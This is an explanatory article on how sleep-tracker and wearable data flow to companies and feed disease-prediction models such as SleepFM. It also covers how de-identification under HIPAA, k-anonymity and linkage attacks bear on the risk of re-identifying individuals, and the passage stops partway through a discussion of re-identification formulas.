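# Privacy and re-identification when sleep and wearable data are used to predict disease

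## What sleep trackers and wearables record and where the data go

Sleep trackers are consumer devices that record a person's body during the night to estimate how long and how well that person slept. Most are wearables (watches, rings, wristbands and headbands) with sensors that rest against the skin, while others sit in or under the mattress. The companies that sell these devices store data from them on their own servers, and researchers have built machine-learning models that use such data to estimate which diseases a person has or may develop. This raises the privacy problems that someone may identify the person in a recording after the company has removed the name, and that someone who already knows whose recording it is may learn things about that person's health that the person never disclosed.

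*Wearable Technologies to Improve Physical Activity, Sedentary Breaks, Training, Sleep, and Safety* (Düking, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers shipped about 560 million wearables in 2024. Oura, which sells a smart ring, has 5 million paying members, according to its September 2026 stock-market filing, cited in Fierce Healthcare's *Smart ring maker Oura files to go public*. Renaissance Capital, a firm that follows new share listings, reports in its company profile that Oura had nearly 42 billion hours of recordings on June 30, 2026. WHOOP, which makes a screenless band, announced in March 2026 that it had more than 2.5 million members and more than 24 billion hours of data. That is about 8,400 hours per member at Oura and 9,600 at WHOOP, or roughly a year of round-the-clock wear. The real averages are probably somewhat lower, since the totals may include data from people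 who have since left.

### What the sensors measure

Clinics study sleep with polysomnography, an overnight test that records brain waves, eye movements, muscle tone, heartbeat and breathing. Specialists use these signals to divide the night into wakefulness, REM sleep (named for its rapid eye movements) and three stages of non-REM sleep, the last of which is deep sleep. Most consumer devices don't record brain waves, so their software estimates the stages from other changes in the body.

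The accelerometer, a chip that registers movement, is the oldest sensor in use. Sleep researchers have put accelerometers on people's wrists since the 1970s and counted long periods of stillness as sleep. *Beyond the Sleep Lab* (Mogavero, Lanza and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method cannot distinguish a person lying awake without moving from a sleeper.

Modern watches and rings add an optical pulse sensor, which uses a technique called photoplethysmography (PPG). The sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which changes as each heartbeat pushes blood into the tissue. Software counts the pulses to get heart rate and measures the gaps between them to get heart-rate variability, the small differences in timing from one beat to the next. Heart rate drops and variability rises as a person falls asleep, and both shift again from stage to stage, so the pulse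 helps identify sleep stages. Breathing causes a slower variation in the same signal, which software can use to estimate breathing rate.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It shows the shape of the electrical signal in each beat, whereas PPG shows only the wave of blood that reaches the wrist or finger a moment later. A sleep laboratory records ECG all night, while the user of a watch or band usually takes a short reading by touching an electrode.

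Skin-temperature sensors track the body's daily rhythm and, over weeks, the menstrual cycle, because temperature rises slightly after ovulation. Headbands with electroencephalography (EEG) sensors record the brain's electrical activity from the forehead or scalp. They come closer than any other consumer device to what a sleep laboratory measures, though with far fewer electrodes.

Bed sensors need no contact with the skin. When the heart ejects blood, the body recoils slightly, and a sensor under the mattress can detect this. *The untapped potential of ballistographic technology in behavioural sleep medicine* (Lin, Meyer and Guu, 2026) describes how software separates the mixed vibration into heartbeat, breathing and larger movements. In beds made by the US company Sleep Number, a pressure sensor inside the air chamber takes 500 readings a second, according to *Unobtrusive Skin Temperature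 Estimation on a Smart Bed*. Bed sensors are good at timing when someone gets in and out of bed but worse at telling sleep from lying still. In one community study that Lin and colleagues cite, contactless systems overestimated total sleep by about an hour and a half.

So a sleep score is an estimate built on other estimates, and its quality varies. Düking and colleagues summarise a comparison of six wearables with laboratory polysomnography. All six agreed with polysomnography on sleep versus wakefulness about 86 to 89% of the time, but on the specific sleep stage only about 50 to 65% of the time. The first figure slightly overstates how well the devices tell sleep from wakefulness, because if a person sleeps through 88% of the night, a device that marked every minute as sleep would score 88%. The tests used older models, including the Apple Watch Series 6 and the second-generation Oura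 Ring, and newer ones may do better.

### One night's data, from ring to partner

Ruth Palmer, an invented customer aged 47 who lives in Leeds, wears a smart ring to bed. When she opened her account, she gave an email address and basic facts such as her sex, height and weight. Overnight the ring records her pulse, movement and temperature. It sends the data to her phone over Bluetooth, and the app sends them to the company's servers. Oura (2026) describes this route in *Data Protection & Trust at Oura*, a document for its business customers, and says it encrypts the data both on the way and in storage. This encryption protects the data from outsiders but not from the company, whose software has to read them to calculate anything.

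Products differ in how much data they transmit. Düking and colleagues write that most wearables send raw data to the cloud, where the company's algorithms analyse them. *Leveraging Smart Bed Technology to Detect COVID-19 Symptoms* explains that a Sleep Number bed analyses the data itself and sends only the resulting sleep metrics. Customers of the Finnish company Emfit can download the filtered signal from its under-mattress sensor, at up to 100 readings a second, according to *Transforming Sleep Monitoring*, and Emfit also uses the data in its cloud to improve its algorithms.

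These differences matter because the same night can exist in at least four forms.

The raw signal contains the most information. At 500 readings a second, a ring records 14.4 million numbers during eight hours in bed. These preserve fine detail about individual heartbeats, and whoever keeps them can analyse them again years later with a better model, looking for conditions that nobody was considering when the ring recorded them.

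Palmer's app shows her a daily summary of when she fell asleep (23:12), when she woke (06:38), her lowest heart rate (54) and her minutes of deep sleep. Oura's *ŌURA Health Privacy Policy* (2026) separates "measured" data such as heart rate and movement from "calculated" data such as sleep phases and readiness, although heart rate is itself calculated from the light signal. A summary contains much less information than the waveform, but anyone can understand it. A few months of summaries show when Palmer works, when she drinks or falls ill, and when she sleeps somewhere else.

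An embedding is a list of numbers into which a machine-learning model condenses a recording. Although a person can't interpret these numbers by looking at them, they can be used to predict health traits. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFM, a model trained at Google on minute-by-minute data from five million people. The researchers reduced its embeddings to 50 numbers each and fitted a simple linear formula for each of 35 traits, including heart and metabolic health, mental health, sleep disorders and lifestyle. For 34 of them, the formulas predicted more accurately than models that used hand-engineered features from the same kind of data. Adding demographic details also helped the largest version of SensorFM less than smaller ones, which the researchers read as a sign that its embeddings may already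 contain such information. If so, removing age and sex from a customer's file would still leave that information in the embedding.

A risk score is the smallest of the four and can be the most sensitive. "Elevated risk of sleep apnoea" is a possibly mistaken statement about Palmer's health that an insurer or a manager can understand without expertise, even though it doesn't show when she went to bed.

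The data can also leave the company's servers. Oura runs a platform on which members can share data with a doctor, coach, employer or researcher who invites them. With the member's consent, the recipient may receive their name, birth date, heart rate and sleep phases. The member can later withdraw consent, which stops further sharing but does not affect data the recipient has already extracted. Oura's enterprise customers include health plans, research institutions and government agencies. WHOOP is contributing wearable data to a research coalition that wants to predict hospitalisation and death, among other outcomes. The companies also use the data for their own purposes. SGI Europe, a sporting-goods trade publication, reports that Oura's filing describes its dataset as a lasting advantage because the company uses it to train its own health models.

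### Five states of data

Companies often reassure customers that they share data only in "de-identified" or "aggregated" form. These terms mean different things, and how much protection Palmer gets depends on which one applies. The table shows her record in five states.

| State | Meaning | Palmer's night |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | The record contains a direct identifier, such as a name or an email address | Ruth Palmer, born March 14, 1979, Leeds; asleep 23:12 to 06:38; lowest heart rate 54; 15.4 breaths a minute |
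| Pseudonymised | A code replaces the name, and somebody still holds the key that connects them | User 7K42QX, born March 14, 1979, Leeds; asleep 23:12 to 06:38; lowest heart rate 54; 15.4 breaths a minute |
| De-identified | Somebody has removed a set list of identifiers | Woman, 47, northern England; asleep 23:12 to 06:38; lowest heart rate 54; 15.4 breaths a minute |
| Anonymous | Nobody can reasonably tie the record to a person by any means likely to be used | Woman, 45 to 54; slept 7 to 8 hours |
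| Aggregate | Figures for a group replace the individual records | 12,400 women aged 45 to 54 slept 7 hours 5 minutes on average |

The third row differs less from the second than it appears to. The name, code and birth date are gone, but the body's measurements are unchanged. Age, sex and region also remain. These are quasi-identifiers, facts that don't identify anyone on their own but may do so in combination. The times of falling asleep and waking can also be quasi-identifiers. Many women of 47 slept from 23:12 to 06:38 on a given night, but far fewer, and perhaps none, also kept the same hours as Palmer on each of the 300 nights before it. Anyone who has Palmer's hours from another source can look for the matching record.

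A record is "de-identified" if someone has followed a procedure for removing identifying information, but whether it is "anonymous" depends on whether other people can still identify the person, given the other data they hold and the methods they have. A record that was anonymous in 2016 may no longer be anonymous, even if its contents haven't changed. If the record in the fourth row is anonymous, it is because thousands of women fit it equally well, which also makes it of little use for predicting anyone's disease. Companies that want to train models need the detail that makes a record recognisable.

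An average over 12,400 women hides Palmer's figure well, but if the average covers only the two women in her office who wear the ring, the other woman can work out Palmer's figure from the average and her own. Oura's policy treats both aggregated and anonymised information as no longer personal data, which is reasonable for large groups but doubtful for very small ones.

### Three ways privacy can fail

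Re-identification is only one of three things that can go wrong with health data, though people often use the term for all of them. A remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

Re-identification means learning whose data a de-identified record contains. Suppose a research group receives a de-identified copy of Palmer's data for the year, and someone there also has her sleep times from an app where she shares them with friends. Once that person matches the two sets of sleep times, they can link her name to everything else in her research file.

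Someone may also learn that Palmer is in a dataset without finding her row, which can reveal her diagnosis if everyone in the dataset has the same disease. Roy (2026), in *The Wearables Debate Is Evolving*, mentions an analysis of wearable data from 117,000 adults by Resmed, a maker of breathing devices for sleep apnoea. All of them had obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep, so proof that Palmer was among them would reveal that she had it too.

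In the remaining case, someone learns a new health fact about a person whose identity they already know, so no re-identification is needed. Disease prediction is most directly relevant to this case. Palmer's ring company has her email address, payment details and nightly recordings in one account. If its software calculates that she probably has sleep apnoea, the company has learned something about her that she did not tell it and may not know herself. Removing names from the files that go to researchers does not prevent this, because the software uses the data in her account.

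Under a partnership that Oura and Resmed announced in May 2026, Roy reports, a member whose breathing data cross a threshold sees a tile in the Oura app that links to educational material from Resmed and offers an appointment with an independent sleep specialist. Many members will welcome this, since many people with sleep apnoea are undiagnosed, and Oura lets members decide whether to share anything with the partner. A disease prediction becomes a privacy failure when the person never wanted anyone to make it, or when it reaches someone who can use it against them. Even a false prediction can do harm, because an employer who believes it may act on it. HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, generally does not cover the data a ring company holds on its own retail customers.

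How much a company could learn about Palmer in this way depends on how well a model can predict disease from the signals a ring records. A ring records fewer kinds of signals than polysomnography, which researchers used to train SleepFM, a prominent disease-prediction model.

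## How a model turns recordings into a disease prediction

SleepFM uses one night of polysomnography to score a sleeper's risk of 1,041 conditions. Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (*A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, 2026) trained it on more than 585,000 hours of recordings from about 65,000 people. It is a foundation model, meaning that it first learned from a large body of unlabelled data and researchers then adapted it to particular tasks. Little in the method is specific to hospitals, so anyone with enough recordings, and diagnoses for some of the people recorded, could try it.

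### Learning from unlabelled nights

A polysomnography recording has many channels, and laboratories differ in which ones they use. Thapa and colleagues sorted the channels into four types: brain activity (including eye movements), heart, muscle and breathing. They converted every channel to 128 readings a second and cut it into five-second pieces of 640 readings. A neural network condenses each piece into an embedding of 128 numbers. The model then merges the channels of each type, so a laboratory with two brain channels and one with ten both produce a single brain embedding for every five seconds. It then combines sixty consecutive pieces into one embedding per signal type, covering five minutes.

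A network's embeddings are meaningless until it is trained, and specialists would need many working years to label so much sleep data by hand. Contrastive training avoids this labelling by teaching the network to match signals that belong together.

The training program averages the embeddings of one sleeper's brain, muscle and breathing signals between 02:00 and 02:05, then places this average among 31 others from other stretches of sleep. The embedding of the sleeper's heart signal should resemble the average from the same five minutes more closely than any of the others. If it doesn't, the program adjusts the network slightly. The program repeats this for each of the four signal types, comparing one type with the average of the other three, which is why the researchers call the method leave-one-out contrastive learning.

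For signal type *i* and five-minute stretch *k*, the network tries to make this quantity small:

$$L_{i,k} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x_{i,k},\, \bar{x}_{-i,k})/\tau)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x_{i,k},\, \bar{x}_{-i,m})/\tau)}$$

Here *x* is the embedding of one signal type, *x̄* is the average of the other three embeddings, "sim" measures how similar two embeddings are, *τ* is a constant that controls how heavily near misses count, and *N* is the number of candidates, 32. If the network can't tell the candidates apart, the fraction is 1/32 and the loss is about 3.5. As the right match stands out more, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero.

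To match the body's signals well, the network has to represent how they change together. When a sleeper's airway closes, for example, airflow stops, the heart slows and then speeds up, and the brain briefly wakes. A network that captures this event in all four signals can match them. It can also use steadier features that distinguish one person's body from another's, so an embedding may contain information about identity as well as health.

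This first stage took about 15 hours on a single Nvidia A100, a widely used data-centre chip. The network has 4.4 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than the billions in a chatbot.

### Linking nights to diagnoses

To predict disease, a model also needs records of people's later health. At Stanford, Thapa and colleagues used coded patient numbers to match the sleep clinic's recordings to electronic health records. The company BioSerenity supplied about 19,000 recordings from US sleep laboratories but had no diagnoses to go with them, so the researchers could use these recordings only in the first stage. Cutting every link between recordings and medical records would have protected the Stanford patients better but made the disease predictions impossible.

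The researchers grouped the diagnostic codes into disease categories and dropped the rare ones, which left 1,041 categories. They counted a patient as a future case if the diagnosis first appeared in the record more than seven days after the sleep study. Because that gap is short, some of the "future" diseases were probably already present on the night of the recording. A doctor who notices something odd in a sleep study may order tests that lead to a diagnosis a month later, and a patient may tell Stanford about a heart condition only after the study, even if another hospital found it years before.

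A second, smaller network takes nine hours of embeddings, condenses them into 128 numbers, adds the patient's age and sex, and produces one score per disease. Its training uses the Cox method, a standard tool for studying the time until an event. Each time a patient in the training data receives a diagnosis, the method compares that patient's score with those of everyone still under observation without that diagnosis, and adjusts the network if the patient's score isn't high by comparison. The scores therefore rank people rather than give percentages, and a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with other people's.

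This second stage took less than an hour because the network made ten passes through the data at two to five minutes each. A company that already stores embeddings could add predictions for another disease with very little computing, provided it had diagnoses to learn from.

### What the C-index measures

Because SleepFM puts people in order, the researchers judged it by the C-index, which measures how good the order is. Suppose a model gives these scores to four people:

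| Person | Risk score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8 | Fell ill after 2 years |
| Ben | 0.3 | Fell ill after 5 years |
| Clara | 0.5 | Still healthy after 6 years, when the study ended |
| David | 0.1 | Healthy when he left the study after 3 years |

Four people form six pairs, but only four of the pairs can be compared. Clara and David did not fall ill while they were in the study, so nobody knows which of them will do so first. David left before Ben's diagnosis, so their order is also unknown. The model ranked three of the remaining pairs correctly, because it scored Anna above Ben, Clara and David, and she fell ill first. It ranked the fourth incorrectly, because it scored Clara above Ben, who fell ill before her. The C-index is therefore 3 divided by 4, or 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5.

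Thapa and colleagues tested SleepFM on 5,019 Stanford patients whose recordings they had not used for training. Its C-index was at least 0.75 for 130 conditions, and was 0.89 for Parkinson's disease, 0.85 for dementia, 0.84 for death from any cause and 0.81 for heart attack.

The C-index measures how well a model ranks pairs of people by risk. It doesn't give any one person's chance of disease, and it stays the same if every score is halved. Press reports turned such figures into the statement that the model's predictions were correct more than 80% of the time, which most readers will take to mean that a person predicted to get dementia has an 80% chance of getting it. The C-index also has little to do with how often a yes-or-no prediction is right. If 1% of people develop a disease, a program that tells everyone they will stay healthy is correct 99% of the time, but its C-index is 0.5 because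 it rates everyone the same.

Many of the pairs are also easy to rank. The Stanford patients ranged from small children to people in their nineties, and age alone is enough to rank an 80-year-old above a 20-year-old for dementia risk. To check how much of the result came from basic patient details, the researchers trained a model on only age, sex, body-mass index and ethnicity. It scored 0.79 for predicting death, compared with 0.84 for SleepFM.

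The researchers made the same comparison across groups of diseases with AUROC, a measure closely related to the C-index. If every person who developed a disease within six years is paired with every person who didn't, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the person who developed it had the higher score. For neurological diseases, the average rose from 0.62 with the basic facts to 0.72 with SleepFM. For cancers, it rose only from 0.73 to 0.76. SleepFM scored 0.90 for prostate cancer, but a high score is easier to reach there because the model is given each patient's sex and women cannot get the disease.

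A ring company usually already knows its customers' age and sex. Their sleep recordings could add only the difference between the two figures, which is real but much smaller than the headline numbers.

### Patients from sleep clinics

About 54,000 of the 65,000 recordings came from the Stanford clinic and BioSerenity. Most were made because a doctor suspected a sleep disorder or wanted to monitor another condition overnight. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that people without sleep complaints and people with little access to sleep clinics are underrepresented. Even the patients who stayed free of a given disease were often poor sleepers, so the results don't show how well the model would rank ordinary sleepers.

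The researchers also tested the model on the Sleep Heart Health Study, which recruited adults aged 40 and over at several US centres. They left these recordings out of the first training stage, then retrained the second stage on 3,291 of the participants. Among 2,000 others, the C-index for heart attack was 0.75, down from 0.81 at Stanford, while for stroke it was 0.81, slightly above Stanford's 0.78. So the method works elsewhere, at least for heart disease and stroke, if it is retrained on local diagnoses. The researchers could not check the other conditions this way because the outside study recorded too few of the same diagnoses.

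### What a flag means for one person

Suppose Palmer's ring company used a model to flag customers who are likely to develop a disease, and that 1% of its customers will develop it over the next few years. Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80% of those who will fall ill, and a specificity of 80%, so it leaves 80% of the others unflagged.

Among 10,000 customers, 100 will fall ill, and the test flags 80 of them. The other 9,900 will stay healthy, and the test wrongly flags 20% of them, which is 1,980 people. Of the 2,060 customers with a flag, only 80 will get the disease:

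$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.039$$

So if the model flags Palmer, her chance of falling ill is about 4%. This estimate assumes a rather good test. An AUROC of 0.80 does not imply 80% sensitivity and specificity. If the scores of people who fall ill and people who stay healthy follow bell curves of equal width, a model with that AUROC reaches only about 72% on both, and fewer than 3% of the people it flags fall ill.

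The flag is still informative, because it raises Palmer's estimated risk from 1% to about 4%, while the absence of a flag lowers a customer's estimated risk to about 0.25%. A doctor could reasonably use it to decide whom to invite for a cheap, harmless test. An insurer could use it too, because flagged customers as a group are four times as likely as average to fall ill, even though most never will.

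A positive result is more likely to be correct where the disease is more common. In the Stanford test group, 283 of 5,019 patients, or 5.6%, were counted as future cases of heart failure. At that rate, about 19% of the patients flagged by a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity would be true cases. Applying that percentage to the general public, where heart failure is less common than among sleep clinic patients, would overestimate a flagged person's risk.

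The 1,980 wrongly flagged customers have a privacy problem too. The company stores a false statement about each customer's future health beside their name, and the statement is hard to dispute. Palmer could use a blood test to disprove a record that she has diabetes, but she may have to wait decades to disprove one that she is likely to develop dementia. Even then, the company can reply that it only claimed a raised risk.

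### What changes without the sleep laboratory

Thapa and colleagues also compared the types of signal. Brain signals predicted neurological and mental disorders best, breathing signals did best for respiratory and metabolic disorders, and ECG did best for circulatory disease. All four types together gave the best results overall. Palmer's ring doesn't record brain signals, so the figures for Parkinson's disease and dementia, among the most striking in the study, are the least likely to apply to it. The researchers suggest that models like theirs could one day run on wearables, but they tested SleepFM only on laboratory recordings.

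EEG headbands are the main exception. M. Brandon Westover, one of the researchers, co-founded Beacon Biosignals, which uses a headband to record people's brain activity while they sleep at home. A sleep clinic typically records a patient for a night or two, but a headband can record the same person over months, which could reveal changes too gradual to show up in one night.

For rings and watches, the evidence comes from other models, and most of them detect conditions people already have, which is easier than forecasting future ones. Researchers can test detection by comparing the model's answer with a diagnosis, blood test or questionnaire from about the same time. To test forecasting, they have to follow healthy people for years to see who develops the condition. Papers and news reports often call both detection and forecasting "prediction".

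### What wearables can detect

The largest published study from Apple is about detection. Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, trained a foundation model on 2.5 billion hours of data from about 162,000 people who had joined a research study with their Apple Watches and iPhones. The model uses 27 hourly measures that the devices already calculate, such as steps, walking speed, resting heart rate and breathing rate, rather than raw signals. It turns each week of these measures into an embedding. It is also trained contrastively, but by matching different weeks from the same person.

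The researchers tested the model on 57 tasks, alone and together with an earlier Apple model of the optical pulse signal. The two models combined detected pregnancy with an AUROC of 0.92. The pulse model alone reached 0.83 for diabetes, and the combination reached 0.76 for respiratory infections. The new model often improved only slightly on a simpler method that used averages of the same measures plus age, sex and body-mass index. It did better on 39 of 47 questions about medical history and medication, with a median improvement of 0.017 across those 39. Erturk and colleagues write that they did not design the model to forecast future health.

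The developers of Google's SensorFM tested it on 13,985 people who had supplied questionnaires and, in some cases, blood samples. Narayanswamy and colleagues compared it with a model that had only demographic facts. These are some of the AUROC values they report:

| Trait | Demographic facts alone | SensorFM |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with high blood pressure | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Diagnosed with diabetes | 0.69 | 0.76 |
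| Diagnosed with a cardiovascular condition | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Pre-diabetes, from a blood test | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Takes medication for depression or anxiety | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Smokes | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Has Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Currently works | 0.64 | 0.91 |

For cardiovascular conditions and high blood pressure, adding sensor data to demographic facts improves predictions by almost nothing, and the differences are smaller than the variation between test rounds. For pre-diabetes, the demographic facts did slightly better on their own. The sensor data help much more in predicting how people live. A watch records when its owner gets up and how regular their days are, which probably explains why SensorFM can predict who has a job. Customers may have more reason to worry that a watch company can infer who smokes, who is poor and who takes psychiatric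 medication than that it might discover a hidden heart disease.

In three of its tasks, SensorFM estimated a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten or thirty years, as calculated by standard formulas. The study did not track who later developed the disease, so these tasks did not test whether the model can forecast it. The formulas use age and sex as inputs, and on two of the three tasks, demographic data alone came clearly closer to the formula's result than SensorFM did.

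### Forecasts from the wrist

Researchers need long follow-up to predict future disease, and the UK Biobank, a large British health study, provides it. About 100,000 of its volunteers wore a movement sensor on the wrist for a week, and researchers can look up which diseases those volunteers later developed.

In *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026) built a foundation model called Sensori from these data and recordings from China, the United States and a second English study, covering 122,640 people in all. Like the Apple model, Sensori learns by matching different days from the same person. It also learns by filling in stretches of the day that the researchers have hidden.

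The researchers then tested whether Sensori improved on a model that already used age, sex, body-mass index, ethnicity, drinking and smoking. They tested present and future disease in the same study population, which makes the two results easier to compare. Adding Sensori brought a statistically significant improvement for 52 of 102 diseases that people already had and made the result worse for three. It also improved the result for 26 of 87 diseases that people developed later. For those 26, the median gain in C-index was 0.064, with the largest gains for neurological and psychiatric disorders.

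So movement during one week does contain information about some later diseases, beyond what a basic health questionnaire provides. But Wang and colleagues found no significant improvement for 61 of the 87 diseases. The results for present and future disease may differ partly because the typical future disease had fewer cases (a median of 288, against 373), which makes small effects harder to confirm. More days of recording improved Sensori's estimates of people's current health, although most of the gain came with the second day. A ring company with years of data may therefore do better than a study with one week, but perhaps not by much unless it studies how a person changes over time.

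In *Accelerometer-derived real-world sleep stages and risk of incident diseases*, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 95,559 people from the same British study for a median of 8.9 years. They used an algorithm to estimate sleep stages from wrist movement and looked for links with 1,049 health outcomes. They found 156 links. For instance, more REM sleep was linked to a lower risk of 83 diseases.

These are associations between groups, a weaker result than a forecast for one person. If 6% of short sleepers and 5% of other people developed some disease, a study of 95,000 people could establish the difference beyond reasonable doubt, but a short sleeper would still have a 94% chance of avoiding the disease. The difference also wouldn't show that short sleep causes the disease, because an undiagnosed illness can disturb sleep.

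The heart's electrical signal may allow longer forecasts. In *The Way You Sleep Can Reveal Your Risk of Heart Failure*, Cassella (2026) reports that researchers used ECG recordings of people falling asleep to estimate their risk of heart failure up to ten years ahead. A single ECG lead was enough. A smartwatch also records a single lead, but only while the wearer touches its electrode, which is impractical when falling asleep. A chest patch or similar device would suit this method better.

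### What customers can already get

SleepFM, SensorFM, Sensori and Apple's model are research models. The closest feature in Palmer's own app is sleep-apnoea screening, such as Oura's notice about overnight breathing. This screening detects a common condition that a person already has, so its flags are much more likely to be correct than predictions of a rare future disease. If 20% of the people screened have apnoea and the test has 80% sensitivity and specificity, half of the people it flags have the condition, compared with 4% in the earlier example. A sleep study can then confirm or rule out apnoea within weeks.

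Models can misclassify sleep apnoea even when they have all the signals from a sleep laboratory, which records more than a tracker does. With all of them, SleepFM distinguished moderate or severe apnoea from mild or none with 87% accuracy, and placed people in the correct one of four severity groups 69% of the time.

Research models may soon be used in products. Narayanswamy and colleagues had AI agents write and test the programs that turn SensorFM's embeddings into specific predictions. The agents ran more than 30,000 experiments and improved on the standard method in 16 of 20 yes-or-no tasks. The researchers also gave SensorFM's predictions to a chatbot that writes health summaries. Four physicians, who didn't know which summaries used the predictions, rated the summaries that used them above those that didn't. Their ratings showed no significant difference between summaries based on the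 predictions and summaries based on people's true test results, but the test included only 31 people and could have missed a modest difference. A customer of such a product might never see a risk score, because the prediction would influence the advice without appearing as a separate item that the customer could question or delete.

### How little data a prediction needs

A company might respond to these worries by collecting less data. Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026) propose something close to this in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*. Their model, StepFM, uses only step counts, without pulse, temperature or raw movement signals. They describe step data as inherently privacy-preserving.

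Yet StepFM reached an average AUROC of 0.73 across 21 conditions, including 0.85 for diabetes, 0.83 for heart failure and 0.66 for depression. Some of this probably reflects age, since older people tend to walk less and to have more of these diseases. A much simpler model using 99 hand-made summaries of the step counts reached 0.71. Wu and colleagues also report low F1 scores for several conditions. F1 drops when a model misses cases or raises many false alarms, and the researchers attribute the low scores mainly to how rare some of the conditions are. Only 1.0% of the people in their data had emphysema, for example, so false alarms easily outnumber true cases.

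Collecting only step counts keeps some information private, such as the shape of a person's heartbeat. A company can still estimate who has diabetes from the pattern of walking and resting. Whether step counts also reveal whose record it is depends on how much that person's pattern of activity differs from everyone else's.

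## What removing names achieves, tested on activity records

Step counts and other activity records can help someone identify the person behind a record with no name on it, but in the largest experiments they rarely did so without other facts about the person. The researchers used data from a US health survey, and US health-privacy law has detailed rules on when such data count as de-identified.

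### The two US methods

HIPAA's Privacy Rule applies to hospitals, doctors, health insurers and the firms that process data for them. Once they have de-identified a dataset by one of two methods, the rule no longer restricts what they do with it. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains both methods in its guidance and acknowledges that both leave some risk of identification.

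The Safe Harbor method lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove. They are names; places smaller than a state; dates more exact than a year; telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses; web and IP addresses; Social Security, medical-record, insurance, account, licence, vehicle and device numbers; biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints; full-face photographs; and any other unique number, characteristic or code. However, the first three digits of a ZIP code can stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, and ages up to 89 can stay.

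Suppose an American hospital held Ruth Palmer's ring data. Under Safe Harbor it would delete her name, email address, city, birth date, the ring's serial number and the date of each night. It could keep her age, sex, income and education, and every heart rate and step count, because sensor readings are not on Safe Harbor's list of identifiers. A lawyer could argue that a long recording is a "biometric identifier" or a unique "characteristic", but HHS's examples of a unique characteristic are details a reader would recognise at once, such as the occupation "current President of State University".

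Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no "actual knowledge" that someone could identify a patient from the remaining data. HHS interprets this narrowly. Reading studies about re-identification does not by itself give a hospital actual knowledge, so it could know about the experiments described below and still use Safe Harbor.

The alternative is expert determination, in which someone with suitable statistical experience judges whether there is only a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify a person from the data and other information reasonably available to that recipient. The expert must document the analysis. HHS sets no numerical limit for "very small" and requires no particular qualification. Some experts put an expiry date on their judgement because computing power and the amount of other available data keep growing.

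In a linkage attack, someone matches a nameless record to a named record of the same person. HHS lists three conditions for this: the nameless record is distinctive, a named source exists, and the attacker has a way to relate the two. Experts also consider whether a fact stays the same over time. A birth date is risky because it never changes, while HHS gives a blood-glucose result as an example of low risk because it varies and rarely appears outside medical files. A person's habits can recur even when single readings that would look fairly safe by this reasoning, such as Palmer's pulse at 03:00 or her steps on a Tuesday morning, do not. The activity experiments tested for such recurring habits.

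### Hiding in a group

A common way to reduce the risk is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if each record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least *k* − 1 others, so that anyone who searches by those facts finds at least *k* candidates. The data holder usually achieves this by replacing exact values with broader ones. Here are four invented ring customers, with *k* equal to 2 after the change:

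| Original facts | Facts after generalisation | Sleep-apnoea flag |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 47, Leeds | Woman, 45 to 49, northern England | Yes |
| Woman, 45, York | Woman, 45 to 49, northern England | No |
| Man, 52, Hull | Man, 50 to 59, northern England | No |
| Man, 58, Leeds | Man, 50 to 59, northern England | No |

A colleague who knows that Palmer is in the table can narrow her record down to two rows but can't tell which is hers. The men are less well protected because both have the same entry in the last column. Anyone who knows that the man from Hull is in the table can learn that he has no flag without knowing which row is his.

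The method works only for columns that the data holder has treated as quasi-identifiers. In a hospital table these might be age, sex and postcode, but a sleep record has thousands of readings that could also be quasi-identifiers.

Suppose a company rounds bedtimes so coarsely that each falls into one of four slots, all equally likely every night. After one night, a quarter of the customers share Palmer's slot. After twelve nights there are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, more than three times as many as Oura has paying members. Real people keep fairly regular hours, so it would take more than twelve nights to single most of them out, but a ring company has hundreds of nights of data. To make the full record k-anonymous, the company would have to blur it until every customer's sequence matched at least one other customer's, which would leave little detail for predicting disease.

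### How few facts make someone unique

Worries about health data with the names removed date largely from the 1990s, when the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 20 dollars. The list gave each voter's name, ZIP code, birth date and sex. An insurance database of about 135,000 patients left out names but included the other three facts, and Sweeney used them to find the medical record of the state's governor, William Weld.

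Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, then used census figures to estimate how many Americans were at similar risk. Five-digit ZIP code, sex and full birth date together were probably unique for 87% of the population. With county in place of ZIP code, the figure was 18%. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the ZIP code estimate with the 2000 census and got 63% instead of 87%.

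Safe Harbor prevents this attack quite well, because it forbids both the full birth date and the five-digit ZIP code. HHS cites an estimate that about 0.04% of Americans have a unique combination of birth year, sex and first three ZIP code digits.

But a dataset can contain many other facts. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, estimated that 15 demographic facts would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. They also answered a common defence of de-identified data, which is that most datasets cover only part of the population, so a match may belong to somebody else with the same characteristics. They showed how to calculate the chance that a match is correct. If *p* is the probability that a random person has a given combination of facts and *n* is the size of the population, their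 two formulas simplify to:

$$\xi = (1-p)^{n-1} \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{1-(1-p)^{n}}{np}$$

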